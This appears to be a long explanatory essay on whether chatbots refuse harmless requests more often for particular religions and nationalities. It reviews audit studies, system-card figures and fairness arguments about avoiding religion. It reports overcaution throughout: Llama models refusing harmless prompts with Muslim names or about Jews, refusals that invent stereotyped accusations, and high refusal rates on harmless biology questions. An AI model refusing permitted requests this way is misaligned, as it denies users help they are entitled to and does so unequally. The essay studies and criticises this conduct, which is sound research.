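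Multiplying the gap by the size of the subgroup makes small subgroups count for less. Suppose 1% of requests are harmless ones about a small religious minority, and the chatbot refuses 90% of them, compared with 10% overall. The result is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, so the chatbot passes. Kearns and colleagues weight by size because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a few cases. This makes sense for records of real people, where the number of cases is fixed. But someone testing a chatbot can write more prompts about the minority, so the group's small size is less of a reason to excuse a large gap.

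Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Khorramrouz and Levy's 10 religions, 21 nationalities and 5 genders would make 1,050 three-way combinations, or 420,000 prompts for each model with the 400 templates they used for combined groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a large family of subgroups for unfairness is computationally intractable in the worst case, although ordinary machine-learning methods often work in practice.

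Khorramrouz and Levy chose their 24 pairings from the groups that models had refused most or least often. This is a sensible way to test what happens when a frequently refused group is combined with a rarely refused one. It is less suited to finding cases like the one in the table, where each religion and region looks ordinary by itself.

### What happens when an audit throws refusals away

Many bias audits don't measure refusals. They score the content of a chatbot's replies, for example by counting insulting words. Researchers often remove refusals first, because a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request" seems to contain nothing to score. Vladimirova and colleagues criticise this practice because it hides unequal access to answers. Some question-and-answer fairness tests, including the one in *No Free Lunch* (2024), have a related problem because they count a refusal as an unbiased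 answer.

Kashif and colleagues examined what audits lose when they exclude refusals. In their test of questions about North Koreans and Americans with a mental illness, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. Llama 3.1's refusal rate was 2.15 times as high for prompts about North Koreans (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.31). Excluding the refusals would have hidden this difference.

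These prompts asked how the models would feel about a person. Another 120 prompts asked what should be done in cases about housing, work, counselling, community resources and care. Llama 3.1 again produced all the refusals, refusing 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

The ratio was smaller in this set, at 1.76, but the gap was larger, at 42 percentage points compared with 38. The inequality is even clearer in the number of prompts the model answered, which fell from 40 in the first set to 27 in the second for Americans, and from 17 to 2 for North Koreans. The ratio of refusals alone would make the second set seem less unequal.

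A labelling error almost hid this result. Kashif and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. The search missed 20 of Llama 3.1's refusals, all about North Koreans, because the model had used a curly apostrophe. The uncorrected search found 71 refusals instead of 91, which lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. In the first set, the search wrongly flagged four answers about North Koreans as refusals because they contained one of the phrases. Reading the flagged replies by hand corrected this and lowered that set's ratio from 2.25 to 2.15.

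The researchers then tested whether ordinary bias measures would detect the gap if the refusals were kept. They applied seven measures to the refusals: two word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), a classifier trained on toxic comments (toxic-bert) and four language models acting as judges. The table shows the share of refusals that each flagged as biased or offensive.

| Instrument | Questions about feelings | Questions about decisions |
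|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2% | 3% |
| HurtLex | 100% | 100% |
| toxic-bert | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 (4.3B) | 86% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14% | 9% |
| Mistral | 2% | 0% |

None of these tools identified the unequal refusals. HurtLex gave North Koreans a worse score once the refusals were included, but only because its list of hurtful words contains "can" and the program had split "can't" into "can" and "t". When the researchers removed that entry, the effect disappeared. The two Gemma judges flagged most replies of any kind, so their verdicts couldn't distinguish between the groups.

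Most of the other instruments treated refusals as clean, which made the results more misleading. In the first set, the Mistral judge flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 3.78 times as often when they were included. The Llama judge's ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03, and Bias-Lexicon's from 2.16 to 1.95. Llama 3.1 had refused more prompts about North Koreans, so counting refusals as clean made the model appear less biased against North Koreans.

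A better judge probably wouldn't solve the problem, because each instrument scores one reply at a time, and a polite refusal looks the same whether the model refuses everyone or only one group. Detecting the inequality requires comparing refusal rates between groups. The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals across both sets, 10 of them on the grounds that refusing could itself be unequal service, but it also flagged refusals about Americans on those grounds.

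Kashif and colleagues recommend a two-channel audit, which reports how often a model refuses prompts about each group and, separately, how biased its answers are when it replies. The audit puts answers that follow a disclaimer in their own category. It needs no new technology, since safety researchers already count refusals.

Refusals can distort comparisons of the answers a model does give. Llama 3.1 answered only 17 of the first set's prompts about North Koreans, and those may have been the least sensitive ones. Comparing those answers with all 40 of its answers about Americans could make the model seem fairer than it is. With paired prompts, researchers can avoid this by comparing content only in pairs where the model answered both versions, although few pairs may remain.

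The study shows that discarding refusals can hide a large difference, but it doesn't show how common such differences are, because it tested only three small models and only one of them refused anything. The prompts were designed to provoke bias, and some readers might think a chatbot should decline to say how it would feel about a neighbour with a mental illness. That view could justify refusing the questions about both nationalities, but not refusing them more often for one than for the other.

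The comparison with North Korea has a more specific weakness. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3.1 may have been reacting to the heavy sanctions on the country instead of to North Koreans as people. They suggest repeating the test with groups not affected by sanctions. Comparing the refusal rates for each situation would also help, because sanctions would more plausibly explain refusals of questions about work or housing than of questions about living next door to someone or marrying into their family.

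## Do language models refuse harmless requests more often for some groups?

Some models do. The best evidence concerns Meta's Llama models, which have refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts contained Muslim names or were about Jews or Latinos than when they involved most other groups. Other models hardly ever refuse a harmless prompt, which limits how much their refusal rates can differ between groups. Anthropic and OpenAI publish overall over-refusal results for their current chatbots but don't break them down by religion or nationality.

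### Names in harmless sentences

Chehbouni and colleagues chose Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, because Meta had documented how it made the models safe. Meta had tested them on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and neutral statements about minority groups, and reported that they gave no toxic replies. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to pass this test without losing the stereotypes behind it. To find out, they did the following:

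1. They took hateful examples from the making of ToxiGen and worked out the stereotype in each. One joked that an Arab called Ahmed would know about terrorists on planes.
2. For each stereotype, they wrote a harmless sentence on a related subject, with blanks for a name and an ending. One was about somebody who "got into the plane to" do something. No sentence named a religion or an ethnic group, because Llama 2 reacted strongly to such words.
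3. They filled in names associated with different groups, usually eight per group, which produced 1,792 prompts.
4. They asked three sizes of Llama 2 to complete each sentence, three times each. They did the same with Llama 1, an earlier model with less safety training.
5. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 21,504 replies by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

Llama 2 refused prompts with Muslim names most often and prompts with White American names least often. The table separates ordinary refusals from harmful ones, in which the stated reason links a group with danger or wrongdoing.

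| Llama 2 model | Ordinary refusals, Muslim names | Ordinary refusals, White names | Harmful refusals, Muslim names | Harmful refusals, White names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (smallest) | 22% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| 13B | 27% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| 70B (largest) | 40% | 26% | 10% | 6% |

The smallest model was eleven times as likely to give an ordinary refusal when the prompt had a Muslim name as when it had a White one. For the largest model, the ratio was only about 1.5, mainly because it also refused many prompts with White names. Counting both kinds of refusal, the largest model refused half of the prompts with Muslim names and about a third of those with White names.

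Names associated with Black, Chinese and other Asian people also had high refusal rates, from about 7% in the smallest model to 40% in the largest. Refusal rates for Jewish names were almost as low as for White ones. Chehbouni and colleagues don't take this as a sign that Meta's safeguards worked well for Jews, because their sentences covered few stereotypes about Jews.

Llama 1 never refused, but 6% of its replies made a harmful association. One reply, for example, said that Esther didn't understand the language because she was a woman and a Jew. Llama 2 almost never wrote anything like this. Meta's safety work had removed most of the open insults, but it also introduced refusals, which were more common for some names than for others.

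### Refusals that contain a stereotype

Given a sentence about a person getting into a plane, Llama 2 wrote that he flew to Hawaii when he was called John, but replied that it was not appropriate to refer to harmful or violent acts when he was called Mohammed. It also refused for Mohammed but not for John when the sentence was about signing up children for an activity. Neither sentence mentions violence, so the model probably associated violence with the name Mohammed.

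Other harmful refusals involved crime. Asked to complete a sentence about why DeAngelo doesn't like living in the United States, the smallest model responded that it couldn't promote illegal activities, including his decision to live abroad to avoid prosecution. The prompt didn't mention prosecution, so a user who sent it would get a made-up accusation instead of help.

Automatic tools can easily miss this. Chehbouni and colleagues ran all the replies through the toxicity classifier that Meta had used, and it rated none of them toxic. Harmful refusals are usually polite and often mention respect or inclusion. The stereotype becomes obvious only when someone reads the reply alongside the prompt or compares it with the reply about John.

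The exact rates of harmful refusal are less reliable than the examples. For the smallest model, the two labellers disagreed 45 times over whether a refusal was harmful or ordinary, and the final count of harmful refusals was only about 160. The labellers needed to see the names for context, but this could have influenced their decisions. The largest model gave harmful refusals for 6% of White names, so its responses sometimes treated people with names like John or Emma as suspicious too.

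One figure must also be wrong. The paper states that Muslim names had the highest rate of harmful refusal in every model, but it gives their rate in the middle-sized model as 2%, which is below that model's 3% average across all groups.

The ordinary refusals are easier to recognise, but they come from a small set of sentences. The researchers' lists contain 56 names, so the 1,792 prompts are only 32 sentences, each repeated with every name. Each sentence came from a stereotype, several of them about Muslims. The study is therefore good evidence that Llama 2 reacted to names when a sentence came close to a stereotype, but weaker evidence about ordinary requests. Chehbouni and colleagues say their prompts were meant to expose shortcomings and shouldn't serve as a general fairness test.

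Llama 2 refused more often for Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima than for Shaheen and Jafar, so a different list of names would have given a different average for Muslims. The researchers had Llama 2 suggest many of the names, and the final lists give Zoyla as both a Mexican and a Jewish name.

Some of the refusals were reasonable. When one model was asked to complete a sentence about whom Hang had married, it replied that it didn't have that information. But it had no more information about John, so this kind of caution can't justify refusing more often for one group's names.

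### Harmless statements about Jews and Latinos

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download, most of them newer than Llama 2. They used ToxiGen directly, along with three other sets of prompts. ToxiGen contains about 251,000 statements on 13 groups, roughly half of them harmless, so this study had far more material than the study with names.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jews and 11.52% of those about Latinos, its two highest rates. The rate for prompts about Jews was almost twice the model's average of 8.61% for all 13 groups. ToxiGen has thousands of harmless statements about Jews, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't state the rate for prompts about Muslims, but it can't have been higher than 11.52%.

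Over-refusal varied much more between models than between these groups. The table shows how some of them handled ToxiGen.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Hateful prompts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 50.04% | 4.22% |
| Teuken 7B | 32.28% | 0.72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.08% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.61% | 0.11% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.58% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99% | 0.05% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.32% | 0.02% |
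| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.64% | 0.01% |

A low average refusal rate limits how often a model can refuse harmless prompts about any one group. Even if all of DeepSeek-R1 32B's refusals had been about Jews, it would have refused about 8% of the harmless prompts about them, half the rate of Llama 3.1 8B.

The models at the bottom of the table also almost never complied with hateful prompts, so a model can avoid producing hate without refusing many harmless statements about minorities. Some of these models were much less safe on other subjects, however. On a collection of requests that also covers violence, privacy and crime, Mistral 7B complied with 14% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek-R1 32B with 16%. Qwen 2.5 32B did well on both measures, complying with none of the harmful requests and refusing only 0.17% of the harmless ones.

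Llama 3.1 8B's extra refusals of harmless requests about Jews don't seem to have come with extra protection from hateful ones. The model followed 0.19% of the hateful prompts about Jews, compared with 0.04% of those about Muslims. This difference is too small to take very seriously, because the overall rate was 0.11% according to one judging model and 1.12% according to another.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude more generally that models overprotect prominent racial and religious groups. The published numbers give this limited support, since the paper reports over-refusal rates for only one model and two groups. It also tabulates the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap for every group, but this gap mostly reflects the mix of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B and Jews, the gap is minus 0.53 points, which would count as underprotection under the paper's own key.

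### Whether people would send these messages

ToxiGen's harmless items are statements written by a language model, and many of them, like the message about being proud to be Jewish, don't ask for anything. A chatbot that receives one has to guess whether the user wants a conversation, a comment or a continuation. Refusing is still a bad response, because a friendly reply would do no harm, but it is a different failure from refusing to explain what Passover is.

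People do send chatbots messages like this. Many of Zo's users wanted company, and someone who tells a chatbot about their religion may just want a kind reply. People using a chatbot for work or homework are more likely to make a clear request, which gives the model more information to respond to. The 16.32% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Llama 3.1 8B would refuse ordinary questions about Judaism.

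The model refused less often on other collections, rejecting 0.53% of the sentence openings taken from Wikipedia and 3.78% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*. But only 80 of the 7,201 Wikipedia prompts concern religious beliefs, so the Wikipedia rate is very weak evidence of how often the model refuses prompts about religion.

The statements about different groups also differ in more than the group they mention. For example, harmless statements about Jews may mention persecution more often than those about Chinese people, and a model might react to that subject instead of to the word "Jewish". Chehbouni and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same sentences for every group, but they had only 32. A stronger test would put each group's name into the same few hundred realistic requests.

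### When more refusals mean more protection

Khorramrouz and Levy used hundreds of identical requests, but all of them were hostile, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group is unworthy of education and healthcare. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024.

All three models refused to write hostile material most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Atheists and Christians had the next lowest refusal rates in every model. Among nationalities, the models refused least often for Americans, Canadians and French people. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates. The other two varied by model, with Chinese people and Iranians near the top for GPT-4o, and Ethiopians and Congolese people for Llama.

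When a request is harmful, a high refusal rate is good for the group it targets. Llama 3.1 70B refused to write a news report hinting that Jews were responsible for global conflicts, but it wrote the same report about Taoists when asked. The refusal withheld help that no one should have given, and it spared Jews another version of an old slander. Taoists had the lowest refusal rate and therefore the least protection.

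A high refusal rate suggests protection only when the prompts are harmful. If a model refuses 16% of harmless messages about Jews, people who want to talk about Jewish life don't get answers to those messages, and many of them may be Jewish themselves. A reader who saw only that models "refuse most often for Jews" couldn't tell whether the refusals protected Jews or excluded them.

Frequent refusals of hateful and harmless requests about the same group may have the same cause. If a model treats any mention of Jews as a sign of hostility, it will refuse more hateful requests about them and more harmless ones too. The results for the two Llama 3.1 models fit this explanation. The larger model was strictest about hostile requests concerning Jews and Muslims, and the smaller one refused more harmless prompts about Jews than about any other group. But the two studies used different prompts and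 different model sizes. It would be better to test one model with hostile and harmless versions of the same requests.

The difference in Gemini probably came from the model rather than a separate filter. Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini with Google's optional safety filter off, then with the filter set to block content that was very likely to be harmful. The setting did not significantly change the mix of answers and refusals.

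Combining groups often made the models more cautious. Adding a transgender identity to a religion or nationality for which models seldom refused requests usually raised the refusal rate a lot. Adding "men" or "women" to one for which models often refused requests usually produced a rate between those for the two groups, though Mexican women were an exception.

The study's templates came from a collection that was 87% synthetic, so they may not resemble what hostile users write. Khorramrouz and Levy also didn't measure how harmful each reply was, so equal refusal rates might not protect groups equally from harm. For example, a report blaming Taoists for the world's wars is offensive, but it is less likely to feed an existing hatred than the same report about Jews.

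### Evidence from jokes, personas and pictures

Later studies have also found unequal refusals, though many of their requests are not clearly harmless. In the joke experiment by Kim and colleagues, the models were more likely to refuse a White person's joke about Black people than a Black person's joke about White people. The gap was 32.7 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the replies and 37.8 when Llama 3 did. The two judges agreed on the direction of the difference for 42 of 44 pairs of identities, so the pattern doesn't depend on one judge. But half of the requests were hostile, so the gap combines refusals that protect people from hostile jokes with refusals of harmless ones.

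*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used a task with less potential for harm. The researchers gave models two sentences and asked how a particular kind of person, such as an atheist, would classify the relationship between them. Mistaken refusals varied with the kind of person, including the person's religion, but they varied more with the model. Newer model families mostly refused less.

Models that accept pictures can have very high refusal rates. *VISTA* (2026) compared six of them on questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 36.6% for White people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% and 58.3% of the time, respectively. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 0.8% to 1.6% of the time, depending on the group.

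Qwen2-VL's refusals usually cited a rule against judging people by their appearance. The rule is sensible for some questions, but it applies equally to everyone, so it can't explain why the model followed it more often for Asian people.

Some models refuse questions about Christian settings more often than questions about Muslim ones. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes questions about political values for scenes at different places of worship. InternVL3-8B refused 72% of them when the setting was a church, 67% for a synagogue and 59% for a mosque. LLaVA-v1.6 also refused slightly more for churches than for mosques, at 21% and 19%. A model arguably should decline to guess someone's politics from where they pray, so the higher rates for churches may mean Christians were better protected from stereotyping.

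The evidence on countries is also mixed. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that refusals of politically sensitive content did not differ across countries, whereas the Oversight Board's study of requests to criticise governments did find differences. Llama 3.1's refusals about North Koreans in the test by Kashif and colleagues remain the clearest case of a gap between nationalities on everyday subjects.

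### What companies report about current chatbots

Some recent commercial models still refuse many harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on questions about biological research, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 3.8%. These refusals concern a dangerous subject rather than a group of people, but they show that a model that seldom refuses in general can still refuse often on one subject. A low overall refusal rate therefore can't rule out frequent refusals of harmless questions about religion.

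Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives refusal rates for harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The model refused none of the prompts without a system prompt, and 0.34% with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's own chatbot.

Neither figure is broken down by religion or nationality. This matters more for the second one. If 1% of the test prompts mentioned Muslims, the chatbot could have refused about a third of those and answered everything else, and the total would still be 0.34%. A rate of zero rules this out, because the model answered the harmless prompts about every group in the test. But the card doesn't state how many prompts mention a religion or nationality, so it is unclear how much even this result shows about refusals for those groups.

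Anthropic also tested the model for bias with questions about two people, such as which of them was forgetful. Only some of the questions included enough information to answer. When the information was missing, the model always correctly answered "cannot be determined." When the information was included, it answered 89.9% of the questions correctly. It was slightly more likely to wrongly answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one.

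The model declines to repeat a fact it has just read, which is a mild form of avoidance. The bias score was only minus 0.91%, where zero means no bias in either direction. Anthropic reports one score for all the attributes in the test, so a larger bias for one religion could disappear in the average.

Anthropic tested for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides and reported a refusal rate of 2.1% without a system prompt. The same method would work for religions or nationalities, but the card's section on bias includes no such test.

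OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. Counting caveats is useful because a chatbot that stops refusing questions about Islam could start attaching warnings to its answers instead. But the card doesn't break down its over-refusal results by religion or nationality either.

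Both companies ran their main safety tests without the extra safeguards they add to their products. Even if they published results for each religion and country, those results wouldn't include the effect of a separate filter like the one that probably stopped Bard from saying where Israel is.

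## Is it fair to leave religion out for everyone?

If a chatbot refuses questions about Islam more often than questions about Christianity, its developer could remove the difference by making it avoid every religion. Under a strict version of this policy, the chatbot refuses any request that mentions religion, while under a milder version it answers questions about religion but never raises the subject itself. Current chatbots are much closer to the milder version, which users can get around by asking about religion.

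### The case for equal avoidance

Strict avoidance passes the simplest fairness test because it treats every religion alike. It also keeps a refusal from being insulting, since a chatbot that won't discuss any religion doesn't imply that one of them is dangerous.

Staying silent also prevents theological errors. In *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, Richardson (2026), who has worked with people of many faiths, describes asking Claude for various religions' statements on AI and finding some slightly off and others wrong. Such errors can be hard for outsiders to notice. The founder of a chatbot for Shia Muslims told Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, that general chatbots had information about Islam but often lacked the religious context to answer a Shia accurately. Newer models aren't necessarily more accurate. Wadsworth (2026), in *AI and Benchmarks*, reports a study of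 some 1,300 questions about the Latter-day Saint tradition, in which models sometimes got sharply worse from one version to the next.

A chatbot that avoids religion also can't take sides between religions. Wadsworth describes a test in which a team at The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, put seven common questions about Christianity to seven AI platforms. The team judged that two platforms nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away, and three gave a range of views. Giving a range of views also has risks. In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Fauria (2026) reports that Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on the Oversight Board, worries that AI will blend traditions until they lose what makes them distinctive, or will favour Western ones.

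Some believers don't want a machine to speak with religious authority. An AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash (Zheng, 2026, *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*).

### How much religion people expect

Wingate and colleagues measured how often chatbots leave religion out when nobody has asked about it. They gathered 343 questions on subjects such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and honesty, none of them directly about religion. Of these, 205 came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and most of the rest came from religious universities and Latter-day Saint materials.

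The researchers then surveyed 1,125 American adults in 14 religious categories, including people with no particular religion. Each person rated ten questions, and most questions got 32 or 33 ratings. The researchers told participants to imagine each question coming up between two ordinary people and to rate whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was about 3 ("maybe").

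For the final test, the researchers kept the 150 questions where the models' answers differed most from what people expected. They asked 27 models each question once, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked all the answers, including its own, for religious content. Even a passing mention of a rabbi or prayer counted. On average, the models mentioned religion in 8.4% of their answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives figures for three subjects.

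| Subject | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The gap is large partly because the researchers picked the questions with the largest gaps. They also don't specify how they turned a five-point scale into percentages, and the figures for people would be much lower if "maybe" didn't count as expecting religion.

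The full set of 343 questions gives better evidence, because the researchers hadn't selected those for a mismatch. Across that set, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.257, where 1 would be perfect. The models mentioned religion less than people expected, and their mentions only weakly matched the questions where people expected it most.

The judging may have been slightly too strict. When one person in the test thought they had made a lot of mistakes in the past year and asked what to do, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The paper presents this as an answer with no religious content. A few more cases like this wouldn't close the gap.

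The paper is also inconsistent about grief. One passage lists grief among the subjects where models mentioned religion most, and a later passage lists it among those where they mentioned religion least. The figures in Axios fit the first passage better. The broader claim that models treat religion as philosophy instead of practical help is therefore less certain than the overall shortage of religious content.

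Even if people's expectations are measured correctly, they don't prove that an answer should contain religion. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026), an article on a Pagan news site, points out that the study didn't assess whether religious content would improve the advice. One of the 150 questions was "How old is the universe?" The paper puts people's expectation of religion in the answer at 65%, but none of the models mentioned religion. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which doesn't seem unfair to anyone.

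The Wild Hunt also notes that the survey covered only Americans and that the study didn't check how well models represent Hindu, Buddhist, Pagan or Indigenous traditions. The researchers come from four religious universities, so they may be more inclined than others to see the absence of religion as a problem. But they published the sources of their questions, the survey wording and the judging instructions, so readers can look for weaknesses like the ones above.

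Companies probably didn't choose this omission as a way to be fair. Wingate and colleagues found almost nothing about religion in the published rules that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their models, and suspect the omission is a side effect of training. Anthropic has since said it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor", according to Fauria. Newer models may behave differently, but Wingate hadn't yet repeated the test on them at the time of an interview with Sinai and Synapses a few months after the study.

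### Advice on changing religion

Chatbots that do talk about religion can treat religions unequally. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* tested 20 models with a message from someone who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. It used 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism, which made 182 ordered pairs, so each change of religion was also tested in reverse.

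GPT-5.4 scored every reply from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. The researchers compared its scores with those of six human raters on 28 replies, and GPT-5.4 came within one point of the raters' consensus 88% of the time.

On average, the models were more encouraging about joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism than about leaving them. They did the opposite for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower.

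Models disagreed about most of the other positions. Buddhism looks almost balanced on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Someone who talks to only one chatbot would get that chatbot's preference, not the average.

The paper doesn't call these differences bias, because religions vary in how much they demand of members and how readily they accept new ones. Wingate, however, told Sinai and Synapses that the unevenness is a form of bias. When a Jewish user considered becoming a Jehovah's Witness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. The warning could be useful if accurate, but Wingate argues that anyone could list grievances about any religion. It is unfair if the model doesn't mention similar costs in other religions, and the encouragement scores can't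 show whether it mentions them.

Wingate suspects that companies worked to remove hostility towards Jews and Muslims after public criticism, and that nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses. This is a guess, but if it is right, chatbots that discuss religion will tend to be fairest to the groups that get the most attention from companies and researchers.

### Making everyone worse off

A chatbot could get a perfect score for equal treatment in this study by discouraging everyone. The researchers define a model's asymmetry as:

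$$\text{Asymmetry} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |J_r - L_r|$$

Here R is the number of religions, J is the model's average score when someone wants to join religion r, and L is its average score when someone wants to leave it. If a model scores 2 for joining and leaving every religion, each difference is zero, so its asymmetry is zero. A model that always scores 6 also has an asymmetry of zero. The researchers consider both positions coherent and use a separate measure, supportiveness, to distinguish them.

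Refusal rates have the same weakness. According to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026), OpenAI reports that 45% of the questions people ask ChatGPT about religion concern Islam and 34% concern Christianity, or about 31.5 million and 23.8 million questions a week. Suppose all these questions are harmless, and ChatGPT refuses 10% of those about Islam and 2% of those about Christianity (both rates are invented).

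| Policy | Refused, Islam | Refused, Christianity | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal refusal | 3.15 million | 0.48 million | 8 points |
| Refuse 2% for both | 0.63 million | 0.48 million | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 31.5 million | 23.8 million | 0 |

Refusing all questions about religion closes the gap, but people asking about Islam, whom the chatbot had already treated unfairly, lose another 28 million answers a week. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

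Equal treatment can matter even when nobody gains a service from it, because being refused along with everyone else is less insulting than being singled out. But the company could also avoid singling anyone out by answering both groups. Strict avoidance makes sense only if the company can't make its chatbot answer reliably, and even then the filter has to recognise every religion equally well. A topic classifier that detects "mosque" more readily than "church" would make the treatment unequal again.

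Refusing questions about every religion at the same rate can also burden some users more than others. For example, two people might each send a chatbot 100 messages a week. One is observant and asks about prayer times, food rules and scripture in 20 of them, while the other mentions religion once. A chatbot that strictly avoids religion would refuse the first person 20 times and the second person once. A test that only compares refusal rates across religions would not detect this difference.

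The burden may also differ between religions. ChatGPT gets more questions about Islam than about any other religion, so a ban on discussing religion would block questions about Islam most often. But OpenAI's figures count questions by topic, not by the asker's religion, so they can't show how much of the loss would fall on Muslims.

The milder policy probably also disadvantages religious users more. In the survey by Wingate and colleagues, the more religious people were, the more religion they expected in the answers, although non-religious people also expected some. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that models readily suggest friends, family and books to someone coping with grief, but not a pastor, rabbi or imam. That may leave out the person a believer would most want to talk to, and a congregation that could keep them company.

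Secular advice is still a sensible place to start because more people can use it. A Muslim or an atheist can follow a suggestion to call a friend, but a suggestion to pray is of little use to the atheist. This default is not neutral, however, because it favours some sources of help over others.

### Asking for a religious answer

The best defence of the milder policy is that users can ask for religion to be included. DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate for Sinai and Synapses, thinks Silicon Valley's approach is for the chatbot to leave religion out until users mention that they are Catholic or Jewish, for example, and then answer with that faith in mind. Users can also save their religion in a chatbot's custom instructions, so they don't have to repeat it.

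This defence also weakens the evidence of omission. The researchers gave the models no chat history or information about the user. A chatbot that remembers someone's earlier questions about Mass may well mention a priest when they ask about grief, and the researchers would have missed this.

But this defence works only if users who ask get a good answer. *AI comes with a built-in worldview. Christians need to understand it*, a 2025 Religion News Service opinion piece by a writer from the faith technology company Gloo, argues that models give secular or generic spiritual guidance even when users ask explicitly Christian questions. Gloo has a commercial interest in Christian alternatives, so this claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, religious users do the extra work of asking and still don't get what they asked for. Asking doesn't help under strict avoidance, because the chatbot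 refuses the request.

Adding religion to every answer could feel like proselytising, as Axios notes. Going by the 59% figure, roughly four in ten people wouldn't expect religion even in answers about grief. Some of them may have left a religion on bad terms, and a suggestion to see a pastor could hurt them.

Wingate would prefer the chatbot to give its usual advice and then offer in one sentence to explore religious perspectives. Believers would then know they can ask, and the chatbot wouldn't be assuming that everyone wants to. The study didn't test how users react to such an offer, and someone asking about the age of the universe probably doesn't need one.

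## When is avoidance a fairness failure and when is it a safety refusal?

Unequal refusal is a fairness failure when a chatbot refuses a harmless request about one group but would answer the same request about another, and the company has no good reason for the difference. People disagree mostly about what counts as a good reason. Those who worry mainly about abuse accept more refusals than those who worry about unequal service or censorship.

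### The case for caution

Chatbots with weak safeguards have written vicious things about religious and ethnic groups. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases besides Tay. Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, completed the words "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity". In April 2023 a campaign group published a test in which it asked Google's Bard to promote 100 false and potentially harmful narratives, on subjects that included antisemitism and the war in Ukraine. Bard did so in 96 cases, 78 of them without correcting the claim. One reply stated that the Holocaust never happened. The war in Gaza began six months later, so Google had good reason to doubt that Bard would handle questions about it well.

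Replies like these may do harm outside the conversation. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize unequal refusals, but they also write that harmful portrayals of Jews and Muslims can lead to more hate crimes. A chatbot with millions of users could spread a slander further than almost any individual could. Mistakes are also more dangerous in a war, when someone might rely on a false report about which road is safe.

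By comparison, a refusal seems to do little harm. Users who can't learn where Israel is from Bard can look at a map. Trolls also target some groups much more than others, so a company might reasonably be more suspicious of messages about Muslims than of messages about Methodists.

The strength of this argument depends on how many harmless messages the company blocks. In the invented example, the blocklist containing "Islam" stopped 200 hostile messages and 9,800 harmless ones. It is worth having only if letting one hostile message through is at least 49 times as bad as refusing one harmless message. If the company could use a trained classifier instead, that threshold rises to about 238, because the blocklist refuses about 238 more harmless messages than the classifier for each extra hostile one it stops.

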